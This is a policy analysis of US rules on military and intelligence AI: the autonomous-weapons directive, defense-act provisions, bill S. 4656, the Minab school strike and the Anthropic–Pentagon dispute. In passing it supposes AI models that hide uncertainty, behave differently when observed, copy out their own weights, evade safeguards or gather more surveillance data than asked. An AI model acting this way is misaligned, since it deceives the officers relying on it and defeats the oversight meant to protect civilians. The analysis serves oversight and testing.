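- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers.
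- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason and state how long the waiver should last.

A section 1061 notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The notice gives Congress more information than the 2024 framework gave the public, which received only a count of waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring a new notice for extensions and regular updates on open-ended waivers.

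Exempt weapons leave a larger gap in oversight because they need no waiver, so the committees receive no notice. If program staff classify a drone as semi-autonomous based on its intended use, the committees might never learn that it can select targets itself.

### Whether the ethical principles still have force

The directive also requires the AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the department adopted in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Under these principles, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" comes closest to a rule on misalignment, because it requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive also requires weapons to follow the 2022 Responsible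 AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which describes how the department should put the principles into practice.

The principles and the strategy therefore still formally apply to weapons, as long as the 2023 directive stands. For the Pentagon's other AI, the principles rest on the secretary of defense's 2020 memorandum, which no secretary has publicly withdrawn. The Department of the Air Force still listed the strategy on its website in March 2026. Congress also assumed that some such principles exist when it ordered the Pentagon, in the 2026 defense act, to assess AI models for "compliance with ethical principles".

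Pentagon leaders have given the principles much less weight in practice. Defense One (2026) found that the department's January 2026 AI strategy never mentioned ethical use and cast suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026). The directive still requires deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, so a weapons program that followed the speech instead would violate the directive.

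The January strategy also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", in a line that Basumallik and colleagues quote. If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, the strategy accepts some misalignment for the sake of speed. The duty to make weapons governable remains, but the strategy gives officials a reason to accept less evidence that the weapons meet it.

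### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 required the secretary of defense to update the directive by September 3, 2026. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known rule. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans for a new command that would lead the military's use of uncrewed weapons and begin operating by October 2027. The article does not mention a revised directive.

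The revision seems more likely to be delayed than finished and kept private, because the Department of Defense publicly announced the 2023 version in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. If Hegseth has changed the directive, section 251 requires him to tell the defense committees, but it doesn't require him to tell the public.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had worried that 90 days was too short. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The military's desire for reliability is a good reason to expect it to guard against common failures,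 which a commander would soon notice, but it is less reassuring about a rare fault in a model that performs well in nearly every test.

### Software that only proposes targets

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a frontier model that summarizes intercepted messages, even if an analyst uses the summary to find someone to attack. Both the directive and OMB's rules exclude cyber weapons, and the 2024 framework's provision on self-rewriting malicious software has lapsed.

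Tools that propose strike targets are harder to classify. The directive covers targeting software built into a drone, because a semi-autonomous weapon system can include functions that point out possible targets to an operator. But the Pentagon generally treats software at a headquarters as decision support, separate from the missile or aircraft that carries out the strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change".

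CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this separation is out of date. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, so software that selects targets and commands drones to attack them should count as one. The argument is convincing for software that can start an attack without a human decision, but it doesn't cover a model that gives an officer a list and waits for a decision. Even if the Pentagon treated that model as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the model would be exempt from the senior review, but it would still have to undergo realistic testing, use data sources that staff can audit, and come with training on its limits.

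### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Maven Smart System shows how much the directive leaves out by excluding decision support. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. According to Air Force Times, the system then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Every regional US command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). During the war on Iran, it included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

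The Iran war began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That day a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the number of dead at 165 or more, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) put it at over 170.

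Press accounts mainly blame old information. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had preliminarily found that the US fired the Tomahawk missile, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, described an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information with one another.

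Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer could see the change only by comparing them with older images. Newsweek reported that US officials also blamed ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

Accounts conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the school. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026)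 reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the findings of its investigation, but it had not done so by November 26. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately.

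In none of these accounts does a model pursue an aim of its own. If they are right, Maven may simply have passed on a bad database entry. Speed could still have contributed, because a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to compare old and new satellite images even with many teams working at once.

The directive covered the Tomahawk, which attacks a target that people have selected, but not the software used to choose targets. The missile seems to have worked as designed. The 2024 framework was still formally in force and arguably made Maven a high-impact use, but no public record shows whether the Pentagon applied the framework's minimum practices. If the directive's rules on testing and auditable data had applied to Maven, testers might have found that an analyst's warning could fail to reach the people approving targets.

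### What the law of war still requires

The law of war applies to US forces whatever software they use, and no Pentagon official can waive it. Three of its duties matter most for AI targeting:

- Distinction: forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
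- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to check that a target is military and to reduce harm to civilians.

These duties fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, so an officer who accepts a target from Maven must still judge whether it is lawful. The Pentagon has detailed procedures for this, including a 2016 manual that requires "due diligence" in developing targets (Federation of American Scientists, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

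The law generally judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a reasonable mistake is not a violation. For Minab, much depends on whether it was feasible to check the site against recent images before the strike. The same standard makes the law a weak protection against misalignment, because if a model hid its uncertainty and an officer had good reason to trust it, civilians could die without any individual having broken the law.

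A commander who knew that a model was unreliable and used it without further checks would have a much weaker defense. But the law of war doesn't specify how to test a model, and it generally doesn't govern a summary of intercepted messages that is used only to put someone on a watchlist.

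## What Congress requires of defense and intelligence AI

President Trump withdrew the 2024 safety rules for national-security AI with one signature, and a later president could withdraw NSPM-11 the same way. A safety rule in a statute is much more likely to survive a change of government, because repealing it takes a vote of both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature.

Congress puts most of its rules on military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. It has passed one every year since 1961, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The House approved the fiscal 2026 act (Public Law 119-60) by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

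The act's AI sections cover more classified work than OMB's rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512 as covering all AI used within the Pentagon, and section 6603 as dealing with models in classified settings. An agency should therefore still have these duties when it places a model inside a national security system. But most of the sections require officials to write a policy and let them decide much of its content. A later secretary of defense could rewrite such a policy about as easily as a president can rewrite a memorandum.

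### Security rules for the Pentagon and its contractors

Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to write a cybersecurity and governance policy for its AI. The policy must address risks including counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits).

Section 1513 applies similar ideas to companies. The Pentagon must work with industry and academia on a framework of physical and computer security for AI, covering threats such as insiders, poisoned data and tampering by an adversary. It must then amend its procurement rules, or take equivalent action, to apply the framework's practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon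 to favor speed, given Hegseth's January strategy, and advise Congress to check that the department weighs the two rigorously.

The department had to update the congressional defense committees on section 1513 by June 16, 2026. Because that update is for the committees, outsiders may not learn how far the work has progressed until new clauses appear in contracts. Still, these two sections probably have the best chance of being carried out. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that security is one area where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, since Hegseth defined responsible AI partly as AI "employed securely".

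Neither section has to cover a model that misbehaves because of its training, and the same is true of the security practices that NSPM-11 orders. A drafter could treat a model that misuses its own access as an insider threat, though the term normally refers to a person.

The act's bluntest rule on models restricts them by origin, and no section bans a model because of how it behaves. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and certain other foreign companies. The secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires the DNI to order DeepSeek's removal from intelligence systems.

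### The model assessment team

Section 1533 comes closest to the minimum practices that civilian agencies follow. It requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write one framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, testing, security, records of a model's development, and "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department might buy, match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, and create a process for approving new uses.

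The statute addresses misalignment mainly through the ethical principles. The Congressional Research Service takes these to be the Pentagon's own, one of which ("governable") requires that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The team could turn that requirement into a test of whether a model accepts correction. However, the principles rest on a departmental memorandum that a secretary can replace, so part of the statute depends on a document Congress doesn't control.

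Congress did not set a minimum score for models. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because standards written into a statute go out of date and are hard to change, but they criticize Congress for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Without a threshold in the law, the team decides what counts as failure, and the team works for a department that wants to move fast. The January strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board to remove whatever slows AI down. Kraus concludes that the framework might turn out to be less about safety than the statute's wording suggests.

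The schedule is slow for a technology that changes several times a year.

| Date | What is due | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1, 2026 | Steering committee on advanced AI exists | No duty to tell anyone outside the department |
| June 1, 2026 | Assessment team exists | Defense committees, in a briefing within 30 days |
| June 16, 2026 | Update on security rules for contractors | Defense committees |
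| January 31, 2027 | Steering committee's report | Congress |
| June 1, 2027 | Assessment framework | Defense committees, in a briefing within 30 days |
| December 31, 2027 | Steering committee ends | |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessments of major AI systems | Defense committees, in a briefing within 30 days |
| December 31, 2030 | Assessment team ends | |

NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to speed up its purchases of new models by October 3, 2026, eight months before the framework is due. The department could therefore adopt several generations of frontier models before it has a common way to assess any of them. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate the faster procurement with the team's guidelines. The briefings give Congress regular chances to ask about this, which the steering committee does not.

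### Why a powerful model with few users could escape

The duty to finish assessments by January 2028 applies only to "major" systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 users a year within the department. The definition excludes systems that are used only for research, development or testing and have not been deployed for operations.

Some threshold is reasonable, since the Pentagon can't examine every small program at once. But the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a tool could do. Suppose 40,000 soldiers a year ask the payroll assistant about their allowances, while 60 officers at one headquarters use the same frontier model to propose strike targets. Only the assistant counts as a major system, even though a fault in it would usually cost someone money and a fault in the targeting tool could kill people.

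The result could change if the Pentagon counted users of the underlying model instead of users of each tool. The 60 officers would then be counted with a very large number of other users, and the model would easily qualify. But assessing the model in its most common job would reveal little about the targeting tool, because a model that answers pay questions honestly could still exaggerate its confidence when an officer presses it for targets.

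Some other powerful uses would probably have few users however the Pentagon counts them. A unit that breaks into foreign computer networks might have 30 people with access to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A drone squadron might have fewer than 500 operators. Counting users also works badly for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because one person can direct many copies of a model. Models that do more work alone need fewer users, so the threshold is most likely to miss the systems that people supervise least.

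The Maven Smart System would almost certainly be major, since every regional command uses it.

Basumallik and colleagues raise a similar objection. They suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess small or experimental systems, and perhaps require standards for them. The team could act without a new law because it can set assessment levels by risk, so it could examine a tool with 60 users more closely than one with 40,000. However, the January 2028 deadline wouldn't apply to the smaller tool.

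The research exclusion is better justified, because an untested model cannot yet have passed its tests. But the exclusion assumes that a model is harmless until someone deploys it, which is less true of a model that has access to a live network and could take an unauthorized action during a trial.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which must prepare the Pentagon for much more capable AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act doesn't define AGI, though an earlier version of the bill described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

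By January 31, 2027, the committee must give Congress:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks
- a forecast of how the most advanced models and related technologies will develop
- an analysis of how such AI would affect military operations, training and resources
- a strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse"
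- an assessment of what adversaries are likely to do with AI, and of ways to counter it

This is probably the act's best opportunity for work on misalignment. A policy on the risks of AI that approaches human ability would be incomplete if it ignored models that evade control. The senior officials on the committee could order tests for such behavior across the department, but Congress didn't require them to. A report that discussed only Chinese AI and misuse by people would arguably satisfy the act's wording.

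Congress also gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the busy senior officials on the committee may hand the work to subordinates who write an adequate report and postpone the difficult disagreements. By June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, they had found no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so this is weak evidence of delay. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

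Congress usually enforces duties like these through letters and hearings, but section 1509 of the same act limits spending on a large command-and-control project until the secretary of defense supplies a framework for guiding its investments and measuring progress. Adding a similar condition to section 1533 or 1535 would give the Pentagon a much stronger reason to meet its deadlines.

### Testing in the intelligence agencies

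The act treats intelligence agencies separately. Like sections 1512 and 1513, section 6601 addresses threats from intruders. It requires the NSA to write security guidance that helps protect AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments.

Sections 6602 and 6603 deal more directly with how models behave. Under section 6602, each intelligence agency must track the safety, fairness, lawfulness and "trustworthiness" of the AI it buys or builds, among other qualities. The intelligence community's chief information officer and chief AI officer must also identify common AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and support reuse through policies and contract terms. Section 6603 requires policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, and its list of qualities also includes safety and trustworthiness. Kraus describes these standards as risk-based.

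Summarizing intercepted messages should count as a common use under section 6603, which probably imposes the most direct duty to test AI for that work in any public statute. The section applies to agencies that OMB excused from its minimum practices. An agency could test trustworthiness seriously by planting important messages in a sample and checking whether the model leaves them out, or by comparing the model's behavior when it seems to be observed with its behavior when it doesn't. But the statute's wording doesn't require a particular test. An agency could also ask analysts whether they trust the tool, which would be nearly useless against a model that was good at seeming reliable.

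Test quality matters more when agencies reuse results. If the NSA tests a model well, other agencies can benefit, but a fault it misses could spread to all of them. The agency that uses the AI is responsible for tracking it, so staff who chose a tool may also be the ones judging it, and the public is unlikely to see classified results. That leaves the agencies and the congressional committees that oversee them to make sure the tests are good.

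Other parts of the act affect testing indirectly. Section 1507 prevents the secretary of defense from eliminating certain teams that attack Pentagon systems to find weaknesses unless Congress first receives a certification. Section 218 creates an alternative testing path for new software programs, meant to "enhance agility". Section 1534 sets up isolated computing environments where staff can try AI without affecting live systems. Those environments would be a good place to look for unintended behavior, although Basumallik and colleagues say they are mainly for training and faster adoption.

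### Human control of nuclear launch

Existing law on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement of policy. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include verifying that orders come from the command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive action by humans.

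NSPM-11 could not repeal that section, so this part of the policy remained in force after the 2024 framework ended. But the framework's rule also covered the information that reaches the president, while the statute is clearest about carrying out the president's decision. A false warning of incoming missiles from a model could therefore lead to a launch even with every human step in place.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. Liang reports that it would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sought the same ban in 2023. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a wider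 ban that includes targeting in a separate bill, S. 4656.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The fiscal 2027 defense authorization act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee finished its own on June 10. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate bill was still the committee version.

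On December 8 the House committee released the 4,110-page final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Smith reported that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. The AI rules below come from the June committee drafts, and negotiators could have changed or dropped any of them.

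#### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate draft would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its senior review of autonomous weapons. It would also make the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. According to Liang, a system would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop it, include a fail-safe for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

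The record-keeping rule would help investigators after a mistaken strike, because they could see which data a system had relied on. The "logic" is harder to record for a frontier model, which can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what actually produced its choice. Even a complete record could therefore mislead investigators.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, near misses and "unintended behavior". Misalignment fits well in the last category. Recording near misses is also important because a rare fault may appear many times without consequences before it kills anyone. But operators would have to recognize the behavior and report it, and they are least likely to recognize deception.

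The Senate Armed Services Committee still supports autonomous weapons. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the committee highlights a provision that would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft's safety language largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted that language, which makes it more likely to last than a proposal with support from one party. Liang notes that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic bills.

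Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. If Congress turned the directive into law without mentioning waivers, a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide whether the deputy secretary of defense could still grant them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let strict rules expire after a year or two, which would force it to reconsider them. This would suit a fast-moving technology, but the rules would lose some of the durability that makes a statute useful.

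#### The House provisions

The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes two AI programs: one for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense (section 1501), and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (section 1512). The two would work together only if a report of a serious incident could delay a deployment. Otherwise, the Pentagon could install a new model across the department while reports about the previous one were still unread.

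The House draft would also give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days under NSPM-11. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. Naming people in advance should make an investigation easier, but a named officer may still have no quick way to stop the system.

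The committee also adopted provisions for transparency and reporting on the investigation into the strike on the school in Minab, according to the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether Maven or Claude contributed to the error, but Congress may find out if the provisions survive in the final act.

### S. 4656 and reports of deceptive behavior

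The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would require reports when a frontier model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. No section of the fiscal 2026 act requires such reports.

The duty would work through contracts. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to add a reporting clause to its existing agreements with companies that develop or provide frontier models, and new agreements would need one after 30 days. The clause would set two time limits:

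- 72 hours for the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), foreign attempts to obtain a company's secrets, compromised suppliers, or tampering with training data and safety filters. A model's own attempt to copy its weights out counts as a theft.
- Seven days for serious security flaws and for "materially concerning model behavior". The bill's examples of such behavior include deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action, as well as a marked increase in hacking ability.

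The report would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. It would have to describe the incident, assess its effect on the Pentagon's missions and list what the company had done about it. The secretary of defense would pass it to other offices, including the NSA's AI Security Center, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. The same notice would be due if the Pentagon discovered the incident itself.

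The reporting section would fill part of the gap that NSPM-11 leaves when a developer finds a dangerous fault, such as a targeting model that understates its uncertainty. The developer would have a week to report the fault to a specific official. Congress would be notified a week after that, and the notice would have to describe any action the Pentagon had taken or planned. But the section would not require the Pentagon to suspend the tool in the meantime, so a faulty model could stay in use for two weeks of an air campaign.

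The duty has other weak points. It covers only models that the secretary of defense designates as frontier models, so a secretary who disliked the law could designate few. A company must report concerning behavior only if it had not previously disclosed that behavior to the Pentagon, and a broad warning that a model "may sometimes deceive users" might be enough to avoid later reports. The Pentagon could close that loophole by demanding specific disclosures in the guidance that the bill requires within 90 days. A company also can report only what it finds, and it may never see how a model behaves on a classified network that it cannot reach.

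The bill would also set rules for the Pentagon's own use of AI. It would classify several uses as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons, certain cyber operations and AI that recommends targets for lethal strikes. An official at the level of under secretary or above, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve each application in writing after checking that the department had completed the required steps. These include realistic testing, legal review, procedures for shutting the system down, records that investigators can audit, and continuous monitoring.

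A tool that proposes strike targets would therefore need senior approval even if it had 60 users and an officer made every decision. Neither section 1533 nor Directive 3000.09 clearly guarantees such approval. The armed services committees would receive notice 15 days before the first deployment of each category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

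The bill would restrict the armed drone much more than the directive does. It would ban autonomous weapons except for a few groups, such as systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks, and the secretary of defense would have to certify that each excepted system met conditions on testing and human control. A drone that searched an area and selected which trucks to attack on its own would be illegal. Semi-autonomous drones would remain legal if none of their modes was intended to be autonomous, so the bill, like the directive, relies on intended use.

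The bill's prospects are poor. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which wants to expand the use of autonomous weapons, while the bill would ban most of them. Eight days after the referral, the committee finished its defense draft and based the AI sections mainly on the Reed and Coons bill instead. Unless both chambers pass this bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

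The reporting clause has a better chance of passing if Congress separates it from the bans, because it would not restrict how commanders fight and both committees' June drafts already included some form of incident reporting. Kraus observes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense act, so a future defense bill is the most likely place for the clause to reappear.

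## The Anthropic dispute and safety limits set by contract

A developer can also limit military use of its model through its usage policy, the contract terms that say what customers may do with it. These terms can apply inside a national security system (NSS), where OMB's civilian rules don't, and a president cannot withdraw them by memorandum. But they bind only customers that accept them, and in early 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting Anthropic's terms.

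### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's position in an AI strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The same memorandum treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but does not define alignment or say how imperfect a model may be. The chief digital and AI officer must measure how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy their tools and write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which here mainly means freedom from ideological tuning. The memorandum does not require a benchmark for whether a model pursues the aims its users gave it.

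Safety is an argument for some of this haste, because developers often correct faults in newer models and a slow approval process leaves soldiers with the older ones. But the memorandum calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for rare or hidden behavior. It also lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers".

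The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so it cannot waive the duties in the defense authorization acts. Read literally, that rule lets it waive the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary of defense waive its senior review.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The most detailed public account of the negotiations is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations,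 but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

For a time the Pentagon accepted those limits. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

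On February 26, Amodei (2026) explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a profile of each person in a whole population. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had "not yet caught up".

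His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense, but wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but he wrote that the department had not accepted.

One of Anthropic's private arguments concerned misalignment. In an email that Lin quotes, the company warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended" if it were used for domestic surveillance. Banning that use would prevent the harm without anyone having to show that the model behaves as intended.

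### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. He refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

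At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to apply the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then banned Claude or began removing it.

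The formal determination came on March 3 and relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this objection to press reports about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Lin, Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

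The government's other actions fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic was a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA were beginning to use it.

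### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
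| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Latest known position | Void; the government says it will appeal | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Lin (2026) blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Her August order made the result permanent. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 targets covert acts such as hacking, so it doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of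 Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government would appeal.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with wartime military purchases (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to exclude it (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

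Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. As Bot Mutiny describes the opinion, they held that a company can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using a model "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

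Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the majority's reading means that Anthropic's replacement must either accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

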